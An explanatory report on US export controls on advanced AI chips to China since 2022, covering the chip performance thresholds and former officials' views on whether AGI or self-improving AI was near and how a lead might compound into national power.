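# The belief that AGI or self-improving AI might be near, and its role in US technology restrictions on China

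## What did the United States restrict, and what do AGI and self-improving AI mean?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the chips used to build advanced artificial intelligence, and of many of the machines that make such chips. The rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that decides which commercial goods and technologies need an export licence. The bureau's published reasons concern Chinese weapons, military modernisation, surveillance and human rights. Some former officials have since described another worry, that AI was nearing a stage that would give the first country to reach it a large military and economic advantage.

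That stage goes by several names, which mean different things. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, though no definition is universally accepted. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as AI that works with a high degree of independence and does most economically valuable work better than people. A system might pass every written exam and still not meet that definition because it loses track of a project after a week. So two people who both expect AGI in five years may be expecting different things. Superintelligence is an AI system far beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual fields.

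Self-improving AI, also called recursive self-improvement, is AI that does much of the work of building more capable AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that if designing machines is an intellectual task, then a machine that is better than people at intellectual tasks can design a better machine. In AI laboratories today, the work consists of proposing a change to how a model learns, writing the code, running the experiment and interpreting the result. A model that took over most of those steps would speed up the development of its successor, which could speed up the next one. This cycle accelerates only if each generation adds more research ability than the next improvement requires, and it may stall if experiments need more computing power than the laboratory has. Self-improving AI need not be AGI, since a system could be excellent at AI research and mediocre at law or teaching.

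The former officials use "inflection point" to mean a stage of AI progress that could give a nation major military and economic advantages. The term describes an effect on the balance of power, whereas AGI describes what a machine can do. A system that was excellent at breaking into computer networks but poor at most other things might bring about an inflection point without being AGI, and AGI might not bring one about if every country acquired it in the same month.

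### Why chips

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Developers train a model by feeding it text, images or other data and adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve its output. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months.

Developers also need data and algorithms, but a government would struggle to withhold either, because researchers can copy datasets, publish methods or carry them abroad in their heads. Chips are easier to control because they have to be manufactured and shipped, and a large training run needs so many of them, and so much electricity, that the purchases are hard to hide. Production of these chips also depends on a few companies. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures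 them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and American firms supply much of the remaining factory equipment and design software. A government with authority over a handful of these firms can affect what the rest of the world can buy.

The control still has gaps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) cites reports that Chinese companies bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries or used such chips in data centres outside China. A customer can train a model remotely on chips in a foreign data centre. Better algorithms also get more out of each chip, so a country can build more capable AI even if its supply of compute stays the same.

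### From one company to a whole country, 2019 to 2022

The chip restrictions grew out of measures against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones. In May 2019 the bureau put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that officials have reason to think are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed organisation the goods its entry covers. The listing covered Huawei and 114 related companies, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. It applied even to off-the-shelf components and ordinary commercial software, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Commerce Tightens Huawei Restrictions, Aims to Close Loopholes*.

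That left a gap, because Huawei designed its own chips and ordered them from factories outside the United States, so no American company handled the finished product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) responded in May 2020 by widening the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods that foreign firms make with American technology. Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs a chip and a factory in Taiwan makes it, with no American parts inside. If the factory uses specified kinds of American equipment or software, the chip counts as a direct product of American technology, and the Taiwanese firm needs a US licence to ship it to a listed buyer in China. The rule is effective because almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools.

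The May 2020 version targeted chips that Huawei designed. On 17 August the bureau extended it to foreign-made items destined for any Huawei equipment, and to any transaction in which a listed Huawei company was buyer, consignee or end user. The Commerce Department said the change was meant to put the same restrictions on foreign chips that depend on American technology as on comparable American chips. The bureau also added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the list that day.

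On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved from restricting a company to restricting a country. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau pointed to a weakness in some of the older controls, which applied only when an American knew that his work was helping a forbidden weapons programme. It argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector, made it harder to tell how a product would finally be used. It therefore based the new restrictions on the technology itself and on China as the destination.

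The October 2022 controls covered advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, specified chips and other goods for Chinese supercomputers above a set computing capacity, and certain equipment for making advanced chips. For a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, they covered any item under US export jurisdiction, if the supplier knew where it was going. They also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting the most advanced Chinese chip factories, even with goods that had no American content. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the agency gave the thresholds that bring a Chinese factory under the rule:

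- logic chips, which do the calculating, of the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or finer, where they use modern non-planar transistors;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less (half-pitch is a measure of how tightly the circuits pack together);
- NAND flash, which stores data, with 128 layers or more.

Officials applied a presumption of denial to most licence applications, but judged those for factories in China owned by American or allied companies case by case. The bureau also wrote a new version of the foreign direct product rule that covered advanced chips bound for anyone in China. The earlier Huawei version had applied only to dealings with listed Huawei companies. A stricter version covered 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including several national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

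The bureau put the restrictions into force in stages over two weeks and invited public comment only afterwards. A year later, it defended the haste by arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stock up on the restricted equipment and components.

### How officials measure a chip

The 2022 limits on chips had two parts, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. One was processing performance, which officials calculate like this:

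processing performance = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. The limit for the first part was 4,800. The second part was the speed at which the chip exchanges data with chips other than its working memory, and the limit was 600 gigabytes per second.

The rule multiplies speed by bit length because raw speed depends on precision. A typical AI chip does about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so a manufacturer could make one chip look fast or slow by choosing which operations to count. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If the product differs between precisions, the highest one counts. Officials use the best figure the manufacturer claims in its manual or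 brochure, but they ignore the gains that some chips make by skipping zeros in the data.

Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020 and became a standard chip for training large models, performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4 per cent above the limit. (The bureau's method does not count the 624 trillion operations Nvidia also advertises for a mode that skips zeros.) The A100's links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit for such links. The chip therefore needed a licence for export to China.

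The rule included a limit on data speed because training a large model takes thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links between them are slow, the processors sit idle while they wait for one another. On this reasoning, a fast chip with slow links looked less dangerous. Nvidia designed the A800 around this distinction and offered it to Chinese customers within weeks of the rule. It had the same processing performance as the A100, 4,992, but its links were cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The rule required a licence only for chips that reached both limits, so the A800 didn't need one.

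### Tightening and widening, 2023 to 2025

By October 2023 officials had concluded that the data-speed limit exempted too many chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that certain chips not covered by the 2022 rules could train AI models almost as well as those that were covered. It removed the data-speed test, a change that the law firm Baker McKenzie described as a way to counter workarounds. From 17 November 2023 any data-centre chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more, including the A800, needed a licence regardless of the speed of its links.

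The bureau also added a second measure, performance density, to stop buyers from getting around the limit by wiring together several small chips, each below 4,800. Performance density is processing performance divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, so it stays the same when a designer splits a chip into smaller ones. The A100 has a processing performance of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6.04. A chip that was exactly a third of an A100 would have a processing performance of only 1,664 but the same density. It would still need a licence, because the 2023 rule requires one for any data-centre chip that reaches 1,600 in performance and 5.92 in density.

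| Chip | Processing performance | Data speed | Density | Licence under 2022 limits? | Licence under 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 6.04 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 6.04 | No | Yes, on performance alone |
| One third of an A100 (imaginary) | 104 × 16 = 1,664 | 600 GB/s | 6.04 | No | Yes, on performance and density together |

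The bureau also created a middle tier, below this top one, for data-centre chips that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large models. A chip falls into the middle tier if its performance is at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and its density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or if its performance is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92. Exporters may send these chips to China if they first notify the bureau and it does not object within 25 days. Chips for games and other consumer uses are exempt if their performance is below 4,800, and otherwise require the same notification. Thresholds like these encourage companies to design chips that fall just below them, as Nvidia did with the H20, its next chip for China.

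The 2023 changes also extended the licence requirement for the strongest chips to a long list of countries besides China, because officials feared that middlemen in those countries would pass the chips on to China. The requirement also applied to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China. A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

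The next round, on 2 December 2024, mainly targeted China's ability to make its own advanced chips. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, it restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added two new foreign direct product rules. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, listed this restriction first in *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* and called such memory critical for AI applications. A Chinese firm that can produce a good processor still needs this memory to make a competitive AI chip.

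On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion rule, which extended a policy about China and possible middlemen to the whole world. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three groups of countries: 18 allies free of the restrictions, about 120 countries with a cap on how many chips they could import, and adversaries, including China, with no access. The rule also controlled the weights of certain advanced AI models. Anyone who obtains a finished model's weights can run it without paying for the training, so a theft or transfer would undo part of what the chip limits achieve. The control applied only to models whose developers keep the weights private, because weights that anyone can download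 can't be controlled. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Before that date, the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records.

### The published purposes

The bureau gave its reasons for the restrictions in 2022. It said China was using advanced computing to make military decisions faster and more accurate, to plan and supply its forces, and to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China was also using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other weapons, and was using AI surveillance tools to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". Alan Estevez, then the under secretary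 in charge of the bureau, said in the press release that his aim was to keep sensitive technologies with military applications from China's military, intelligence and security services.

The term AGI does not appear in the preamble to the October 2022 rule or in its definition of a restricted chip. AI does appear, mostly as one of several things that fast computers make possible, alongside weapons simulation and signals intelligence. The bureau also noted China's stated goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and wrote that it meant to limit China's ability to develop AI further "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

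AI became central a year later, in the October 2023 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it wanted to control the chips that can train "frontier AI models" because these models had the greatest potential for advanced warfare. Its examples were unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyber attacks. In their reasons for the 2025 AI Diffusion rule, officials wrote that AI performance had improved strikingly over a decade and might go on improving as developers increased the scale and efficiency of their models. They said that as AI improved, it could help people without expertise to build weapons of mass destruction, and could support powerful cyber operations and mass surveillance. These were forecasts of particular harms from systems that did not yet exist. Neither the 2023 rule's discussion of national security nor the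 account of risks that opens the 2025 rule mentions AGI, or a point after which the leading country could not be caught.

In both 2023 and 2025 the bureau also cited a broader purpose from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind its powers, in which Congress declared that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. An official could agree with that declaration whether or not they expected AGI within a few years. It is just as hard to infer a motive from the technical limits. From 2023 the bureau drew them around chips that can train very large models, a choice that fits worry about self-improving AI but also fits the bureau's stated concern with target recognition and cyber attacks. A preamble gives the reasons an agency chooses to publish, and officials may have had others.

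## What thresholds did officials have in mind, and how would reaching one first bring power?

In the accounts that former officials gave WIRED magazine in August 2025, "inflection point" meant at least four things: specific capabilities, such as automated hacking, propaganda and the design of biological weapons; AGI; AI that builds better AI, so that whoever has it first pulls further ahead; and capabilities nobody could yet name.

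These ideas give a government different reasons to want to be first. A country that gets a hacking tool six months before its rival can use it for that long without facing the same tool. If it gets self-improving AI six months early, its lead might grow during that time. In both cases, several more things have to go right before the lead turns into military or economic power.

Two former officials have explained the stakes at length since leaving the White House. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology and national security policy on Biden's National Security Council, then became head of national security policy at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Anthropic campaigns for export controls, so Chhabra's later remarks also reflect his employer's position.

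Sullivan planned for more than AGI. In 2022 he convened an exercise in the Situation Room on how an AI arms race with China might turn out, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. The possibilities ranged from trade wars to real wars and included the arrival of AGI. In a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he said that high-end chips have narrow uses, such as in a weapon system, and general ones, such as building very powerful AI that gives a country a large military and intelligence advantage. He considered the chips an input to national security either way, and saw no reason to supply a serious competitor with them.

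An official can accept that reasoning without deciding which threshold matters. But to judge how much trade or goodwill to give up for the restrictions, the official has to work out how each capability would lead to power.

### Hacking, propaganda and biological weapons

The steps from AI capability to power are clearest for hacking. An intruder has to find a flaw in the target's software, write code that exploits it, get in, and move through the network undetected. Few people can do this well, which limits how many targets an intelligence agency can attack at once. If a model could do the whole job, the agency could run as many copies as it had chips for.

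In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, from September 2025, Chhabra described an Anthropic demonstration of what it would cost to replicate the breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that lost the personal data of about 147 million people in 2017. He put the cost at well under fifty cents of model use, and the cost of trying the same attack worldwide at under $10,000. These are Anthropic's estimates, and they are for repeating an attack whose underlying flaw has been public since 2017, which is much easier than finding a new way in.

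A break-in gives an attacker a military advantage only if it provides access to something that matters in a war. Sullivan's example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that placed malware in American critical infrastructure. He described it as a direct threat to systems such as water, electricity and pipelines. A government with that kind of access in thousands of places could read its opponent's communications before moving its troops, or threaten to cut the power while they moved.

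This assumes that attackers gain more from the new models than defenders do, though defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. It also assumes that the access lasts until the crisis, and that fear of retaliation does not stop the attacker from using it. The advantage ends when the rival has a similar model or has fixed its software.

Chhabra also had to connect Chinese companies to the Chinese state, because most restricted chips would have gone to commercial buyers. He argued that China's large cloud companies already provide the equivalent of cloud and cybersecurity services to the country's national security agencies, and would obviously offer them AI too. Sullivan pointed to China's military-civil fusion, as the Bureau of Industry and Security had in 2022, and concluded that no one could enforce a promise to use the chips only for civilian work.

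AI could also bring power through propaganda, because a model can hold a separate conversation with each of a million people, in their own language, for very little money. In the same interview, ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, brought up companion chatbots, which some users treat as a friend or therapist. The company that runs one learns a great deal about its users and can influence them directly. Chhabra agreed that this was worth worrying about and called it an extension of the concern about China's ability to manipulate information.

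For a government to gain power this way, the conversations would have to change how people act on issues they already care about, such as how they vote or whether they support a war. A lead in model quality may also matter less than control of the app. A government that controls a popular chatbot running on last year's model is probably better placed to influence people than one with the best model and no users.

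Biological weapons fit the idea of a race least well. A model that helps people design or produce a dangerous pathogen is most useful to those who lack expertise, and a major government can already hire biologists. A contagious pathogen could also spread back to the country that released it. Sullivan listed cyber and biological threats under the risks from non-state actors, and "wonder weapons" and military advantage under the risks from other states. On that view, biological weapons are a reason to control who can use a capable model and to build defences early, much more than a reason to worry about which country has the model first. Chhabra, however, saw a broader national contest in biology. He expected frontier AI and biotechnology together to become very powerful tools, and to leave the United States vulnerable if it fell behind.

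### AGI as a supply of labour

With AGI, the advantage would come mostly from running many copies at once. It takes decades to raise and educate an engineer, who can then do one job at a time. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. For example, 100,000 copies that each worked at a human pace through all 168 hours of the week would do as much as 420,000 people on a 40-hour week (100,000 × 168 ÷ 40). If two countries both had AGI but one had far more chips, that country could get much more work out of it.

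Sullivan said that a country at the frontier could build military capabilities, intelligence capabilities and tools for economic coercion. The copies might design weapons and plan supply lines, or read the many intercepted messages that human analysts never get to.

The economic route to power is less obvious. Faster research should raise productivity and eventually pay for a larger military, but that would take years, and coercion could work sooner. Sullivan recalled that in 2019, after the general manager of the Houston Rockets publicly supported protesters in Hong Kong, the Chinese government pressed the National Basketball Association to silence him. Sullivan argued that if the entire world ran on Chinese AI, Beijing could penalize speech everywhere. This coercion would work only if customers couldn't easily switch suppliers. It wouldn't require AGI, because an ordinary AI system would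 be enough if a country's banks and hospitals depended on it.

All of this assumes that the armed forces can adopt the technology. Sullivan said that bureaucracy, Congress and the big defence contractors might keep the Pentagon from adopting AI quickly, and that China's military was probably better placed to do so. Ben Buchanan, a special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, has discussed the same danger. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* includes the warning that the United States could develop the most advanced AI and still lose a war because its military hadn't adopted it.

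Manufacturing is another limit, since a better missile that an AI system designs in an afternoon still has to be built in a factory. Chhabra said that one of his biggest worries was whether American industry would be ready to use new capabilities, and that an adversary who expects the United States to run out of munitions within weeks will be hard to deter.

A country might be the first to have AGI within its borders without its government being free to use it, because private companies would probably build it. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that companies that reached superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or make exotic new weapons to seize power. He also describes how Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain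 risk while American forces were using its model, Claude, to support operations in Iran.

AGI also may not arrive on a particular day, and much of the military value could come years before or after anyone agreed that the definition had been met. Sullivan used the terms loosely. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, mentioned an argument that export controls would at least let the United States run ten times as many AI workers as China. Sullivan said he didn't know the context, but that the argument left out "AGI, ASI [artificial superintelligence], powerful AI, whatever you want to call it", and who would develop it first. He wanted the United States to be first, but he didn't say what would count as having developed it.

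### AI that builds better AI

Most of the capabilities above would give a country a head start that shrinks as others catch up, but a head start in self-improving AI might grow. This idea builds on I. J. Good's 1965 argument that machines able to design better machines would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Good was mainly comparing machines with people, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to rival projects and countries in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom asked whether the leading project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for it to dominate the world completely.

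Bostrom's answer depended on how long the explosion would take compared with the gap between the leader and the next project. In past races for strategic technologies, that gap was typically between a few months and a few years. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few days, the leader would finish before anyone else had started. If that took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. If it took months or years, he thought either outcome was possible.

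He wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of effective research effort spent on improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As AI takes over the research, optimisation power rises with each generation. Recalcitrance may rise too, because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first. For capability to keep doubling at a steady pace, optimisation power divided by recalcitrance has to double each time, because going from 2 to 4 is twice the gain of going from 1 to 2. The doublings speed up only if this fraction more than doubles each time.

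Segal applies a version of this argument to middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union. He argues that if building models continues to take enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if advanced models can speed up AI development, the gap between the AI powers and the rest could widen until the rest can never catch up. Segal counts China as one of the two AI powers, so extending his argument to China requires assuming that restrictions or something else would leave it too short of chips to keep up.

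Sullivan was wary of this line of thought. He told Labenz that he thinks in linear and concrete terms and has a "hard time" with abstractions such as "recursive self improvement leading to a nation of geniuses in a data center". He said he took extreme scenarios seriously and had asked technologists how credible they were, but he preferred to work on risks he could describe. When Labenz asked about strategic dominance, he thought it too early for either country to declare a position. He did say that no other country should get so far ahead that it could put the United States at risk and leave it unable to respond, which is close to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage.

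He later included the idea in a framework. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), republished by the website Kritik Bakis, sorts possible futures by whether AI progress accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether or not China is racing for the frontier. Combining the answers gives eight possible worlds. A lead that feeds on itself until no one can catch up is an extreme case within one of them, and Sullivan and Feldman decline to treat it as their starting assumption.

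### How a six-month lead might grow or shrink

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what the compounding argument requires. Suppose two countries follow exactly the same path of AI progress, one of them six months behind the other. Capability is a single number that starts at 1, and the first doubling takes four months. After 24 months the leader has travelled 24 months along the path and the follower 18. The size of the lead is:

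lead = 2^(leader's doublings − follower's doublings)

If every doubling takes four months, the leader has completed 24 ÷ 4 = 6 doublings and the follower 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5. The leader is ahead by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

Now suppose AI speeds up the research, so that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before: 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of that series:

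months = 4 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n)

Setting this equal to 24 gives 0.9^n = 0.4, so the leader has completed log 0.4 ÷ log 0.9, or about 8.697 doublings. At 18 months, 0.9^n = 0.55, so the follower has completed about 5.674. The leader is about 3.02 doublings ahead, which is a factor of 2^3.02, or about 8.1.

If research gets harder instead and each doubling takes 10 per cent longer than the last, the sum becomes 40 × (1.1^n − 1). The leader then has 4.931 doublings and the follower 3.898, so the leader is ahead by a factor of about 2.0.

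| Illustrative case | Leader's doublings at month 24 | Follower's doublings at month 24 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time stays at 4 months | 6 | 4.5 | 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 times |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 8.697 | 5.674 | 2^3.02 ≈ 8.1 times |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 4.931 | 3.898 | 2^1.03 ≈ 2.0 times |

In all three cases the follower stays exactly six months behind, but the size of the lead this produces differs. When the doubling time is constant, the lead is 2.8 times at month 12 and stays there. AI progress is exponential in that case, but the contest between the two countries has no inflection point. When doublings get shorter, the lead is about 3.6 times at month 12, 8.1 times at month 24 and roughly 415 times at month 36. At month 40 the formula produces infinitely many doublings, which is impossible, so something would have to slow progress before then,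 perhaps a shortage of chips or electricity, or the time that experiments take. How large the lead gets depends heavily on when that happens.

The calculation also assumes that the follower cannot copy. If it could steal or imitate each advance and stay two months behind instead of six, it would have 7.579 doublings at month 24 in the accelerating case, and the lead would fall from 8.1 times to about 2.2. Sullivan and Feldman list several ways to copy: espionage, leaked model weights, clever training on older hardware, and distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. They add that copying might fail because a rival may get the software but lack the chips, data centres and skilled people to train and run it at scale.

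If a rival can copy superintelligence, they still see some value in getting it first, because a country would be vulnerable even during a short period when only the other side had it. If copying is easy, they advise racing defensively and spending heavily on resilience. This is a weaker claim than the claim that the first country's lead would never end.

Delaying the follower matters more to a government that expects acceleration. If the follower's lag grew from six months to twelve, the lead at month 24 would rise from 2.8 times to 8 times in the constant case, and from 8.1 times to about 40 times in the accelerating one. Sullivan described the chip policy's purpose similarly in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), but did not mention self-improvement. He said a significant lead in compute would help the United States sustain and extend its lead in AI, especially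 for national security.

None of these ratios measures power. A country that scores eight times higher on a capability index doesn't have eight times the navy, and a rival with nuclear weapons can still deter an attack. To turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, the leading government would probably have to act on it, for example by stopping its rival from reaching the same point. Sullivan and Feldman say that if the United States reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to take such steps. They don't say which steps would work or how China would respond.

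### Capabilities nobody could yet name

Some of the worry was less specific. Sullivan told The Wire China that even in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, he and his colleagues were convinced that AI would transform "basically everything". Someone who believes that can worry without having a particular weapon or date in mind, if they also think that such a general technology is bound to produce something of military importance and that the country at the frontier will probably find it first.

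Chhabra presented this as humility. He told ChinaTalk that he didn't expect nanobots to save the world next year, but that no one could say what AI might yield in advanced materials or manufacturing within a couple of years. His most concrete suggestion was that the Department of Energy's laboratories might make discoveries by combining their decades of scientific and experimental data with AI models. When Schneider said it was hard to imagine anyone producing the equivalent of a nuclear weapon by surprise with the AI of September 2025, Chhabra gave no example. He talked instead about Anthropic's work to prevent people from using its models to build nuclear weapons, then about the state of American industry.

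He also thought the unnamed capabilities were hard to explain to others. He said that when the chip restrictions began in 2022, much of the attention inside government was on language models and where they were heading. But people most easily understood that such chips go into computers that model nuclear explosions and design weapons. He said this was true, but that such work was not on a scale that export controls would really affect.

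*A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, criticizes US policy for coming to rest on a fear that China would reach AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages". The lack of detail matters because a government that fears an unnamed capability has nothing to test, and no evidence would show that the danger had passed. By contrast, when Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb in August 1939, he could name the mechanism, a chain reaction in uranium, and physicists could test whether it would work. Someone could also have made the same argument about electricity or the early internet as about AI.

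Chhabra's best reply was that three years earlier, many people would have doubted that AI could soon do 90 per cent of the development work of Anthropic's software engineers. The figure came from his own company, but the general point is fair, because people who had waited for a detailed forecast of what AI could do would have been late. His example supports the expectation that surprising capabilities will come, but it doesn't show that they will favour whoever is first or matter in a war.

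Chhabra's rule under this uncertainty was to accept some collateral damage from the restrictions, and to take more risk the more transformative the capabilities might be. The rule has no natural limit on that risk when no one can describe the capabilities. An official using it would need at least a rough idea of how likely such capabilities were and how soon they might come.

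## How close did officials think such systems were?

After leaving office in January 2025, Biden's officials gave their clearest estimates of when AGI might arrive. By then ChatGPT had made early bets on AI look wise, and people tend to remember their old forecasts as firmer than they were. What the officials wrote and did in office is better evidence of what they believed at the time, but there is less of it, and little of it gives a date or probability for AGI.

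### The evidence before ChatGPT

In an interview ChinaTalk recorded in late 2025, Ben Buchanan said two developments in 2020 convinced him, and others who would soon join the Biden administration, that computing power would decide how fast AI improved. The first was a paper on "scaling laws" by Dario Amodei and other researchers then at OpenAI, several of whom went on to found Anthropic. The second was GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in May 2020.

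The researchers behind *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* measured a model's loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts the next word in a text. They trained many models of different sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose. When they divided the compute sensibly between a larger model and more training, the curve was approximately:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent (a factor of 10^(−0.05)), and a hundred times cuts it by about 21 per cent. These gains were regular enough for a company to estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it. GPT-3 then provided some evidence that better prediction brought useful abilities with it. It had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could often do a new task, such as translating a sentence, when given a few examples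 in its instructions.

Reaching AGI within a few years would take several more steps. The curve would have to continue well past the largest models anyone had trained, companies would have to find the money and chips, and lower loss would have to produce nearly every intellectual skill, including those people rarely write down. The scaling laws paper supported only the first step, and only over the range it tested. It was a good reason to think that chips would matter for building the best models, but a much weaker reason to think that AGI was close.

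In his summer 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong", Buchanan urged policymakers to worry less about data and more about computing power. He told ChinaTalk that he arrived at the White House in 2021 with hypotheses he believed but couldn't prove. He listed three, which were that AI would affect cyber operations, that it would shape competition between the United States and China, and that it would keep improving with more compute. Someone could believe all three and still expect AGI to be decades away.

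The research group AI Impacts surveyed several hundred AI researchers in the summer of 2022. Their combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. In the group's 2023 survey, after ChatGPT's release, that date moved to 2047, and respondents put the chance by 2027 at 10 per cent. An official who took AGI within five years seriously in 2022 was therefore considering a much earlier date than the typical researcher expected. But the researchers' forecast moved 13 years in about one year, which makes it a weak standard for judging officials' views.

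### What officials did and wrote in office

Sullivan's 2022 Situation Room exercise is the earliest sign that AGI was among the contingencies his staff considered. The details remain classified, and Tina Nguyen, who interviewed him for The Verge, mentions AGI in her own summary of the exercise but not in anything she quotes from him. She doesn't give the month, so the exercise may have come before or after the October 2022 controls. Governments also rehearse many disasters they think unlikely, so the exercise is little evidence of how likely officials thought AGI was.

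The written record is fuller for 2024. On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI directing the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments to act. Sullivan later summarised its message for The Cognitive Revolution: the United States led at the frontier but was behind in adopting AI for national security, and its agencies had to move faster. That advice makes sense whether AGI is two years away or thirty, so it doesn't show how near officials thought AGI was.

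By late 2024, the White House considered a form of AI self-improvement plausible enough to test for. In the memorandum, Biden told the AI Safety Institute, a testing office within the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models for capabilities that might threaten national security. These included helping with cyber attacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and automating the development of other models with such capabilities.

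Sullivan presented the memorandum in a speech at the National Defense University the same day. He stressed how uncertain the path of AI was and how much experts disagreed about it. He said the government had to be ready for the whole spectrum of possibilities in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond. That included very rapid progress by 2027, though he did not tell national security staff to expect it.

### What they said after leaving

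Buchanan was the more confident of the two. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show released six weeks after he left the White House, he predicted extraordinarily capable AI systems within a couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency". He said he didn't love the term AGI but thought it would fit these systems.

Buchanan was more careful when Klein asked what he meant. He said he wasn't sure the world would see AGI in the usual sense within about four years, but he expected something like it, with remarkable breadth and, in some cases, more than human ability. Klein suggested systems that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, and Buchanan added that they might replace people in "key parts" of those jobs. His forecast is therefore weaker than the claim in the programme's title. If a system does 80 per cent of an analyst's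 work, the agency still needs analysts for the rest and can't replace them with 100,000 copies of the system.

Buchanan's evidence came from what he called very clear trend lines, which he had watched from the White House, and from AI companies. He said the companies seldom lobbied him for particular policies, apart from wanting more electricity, and mostly told him that the technology was coming much sooner than he thought. They knew more than anyone else about their unreleased models, but they also gained if officials and investors believed them. Klein presented Buchanan as a witness with no job at an AI laboratory, which was fair in March 2025. In the later ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan disclosed that he was advising Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies.

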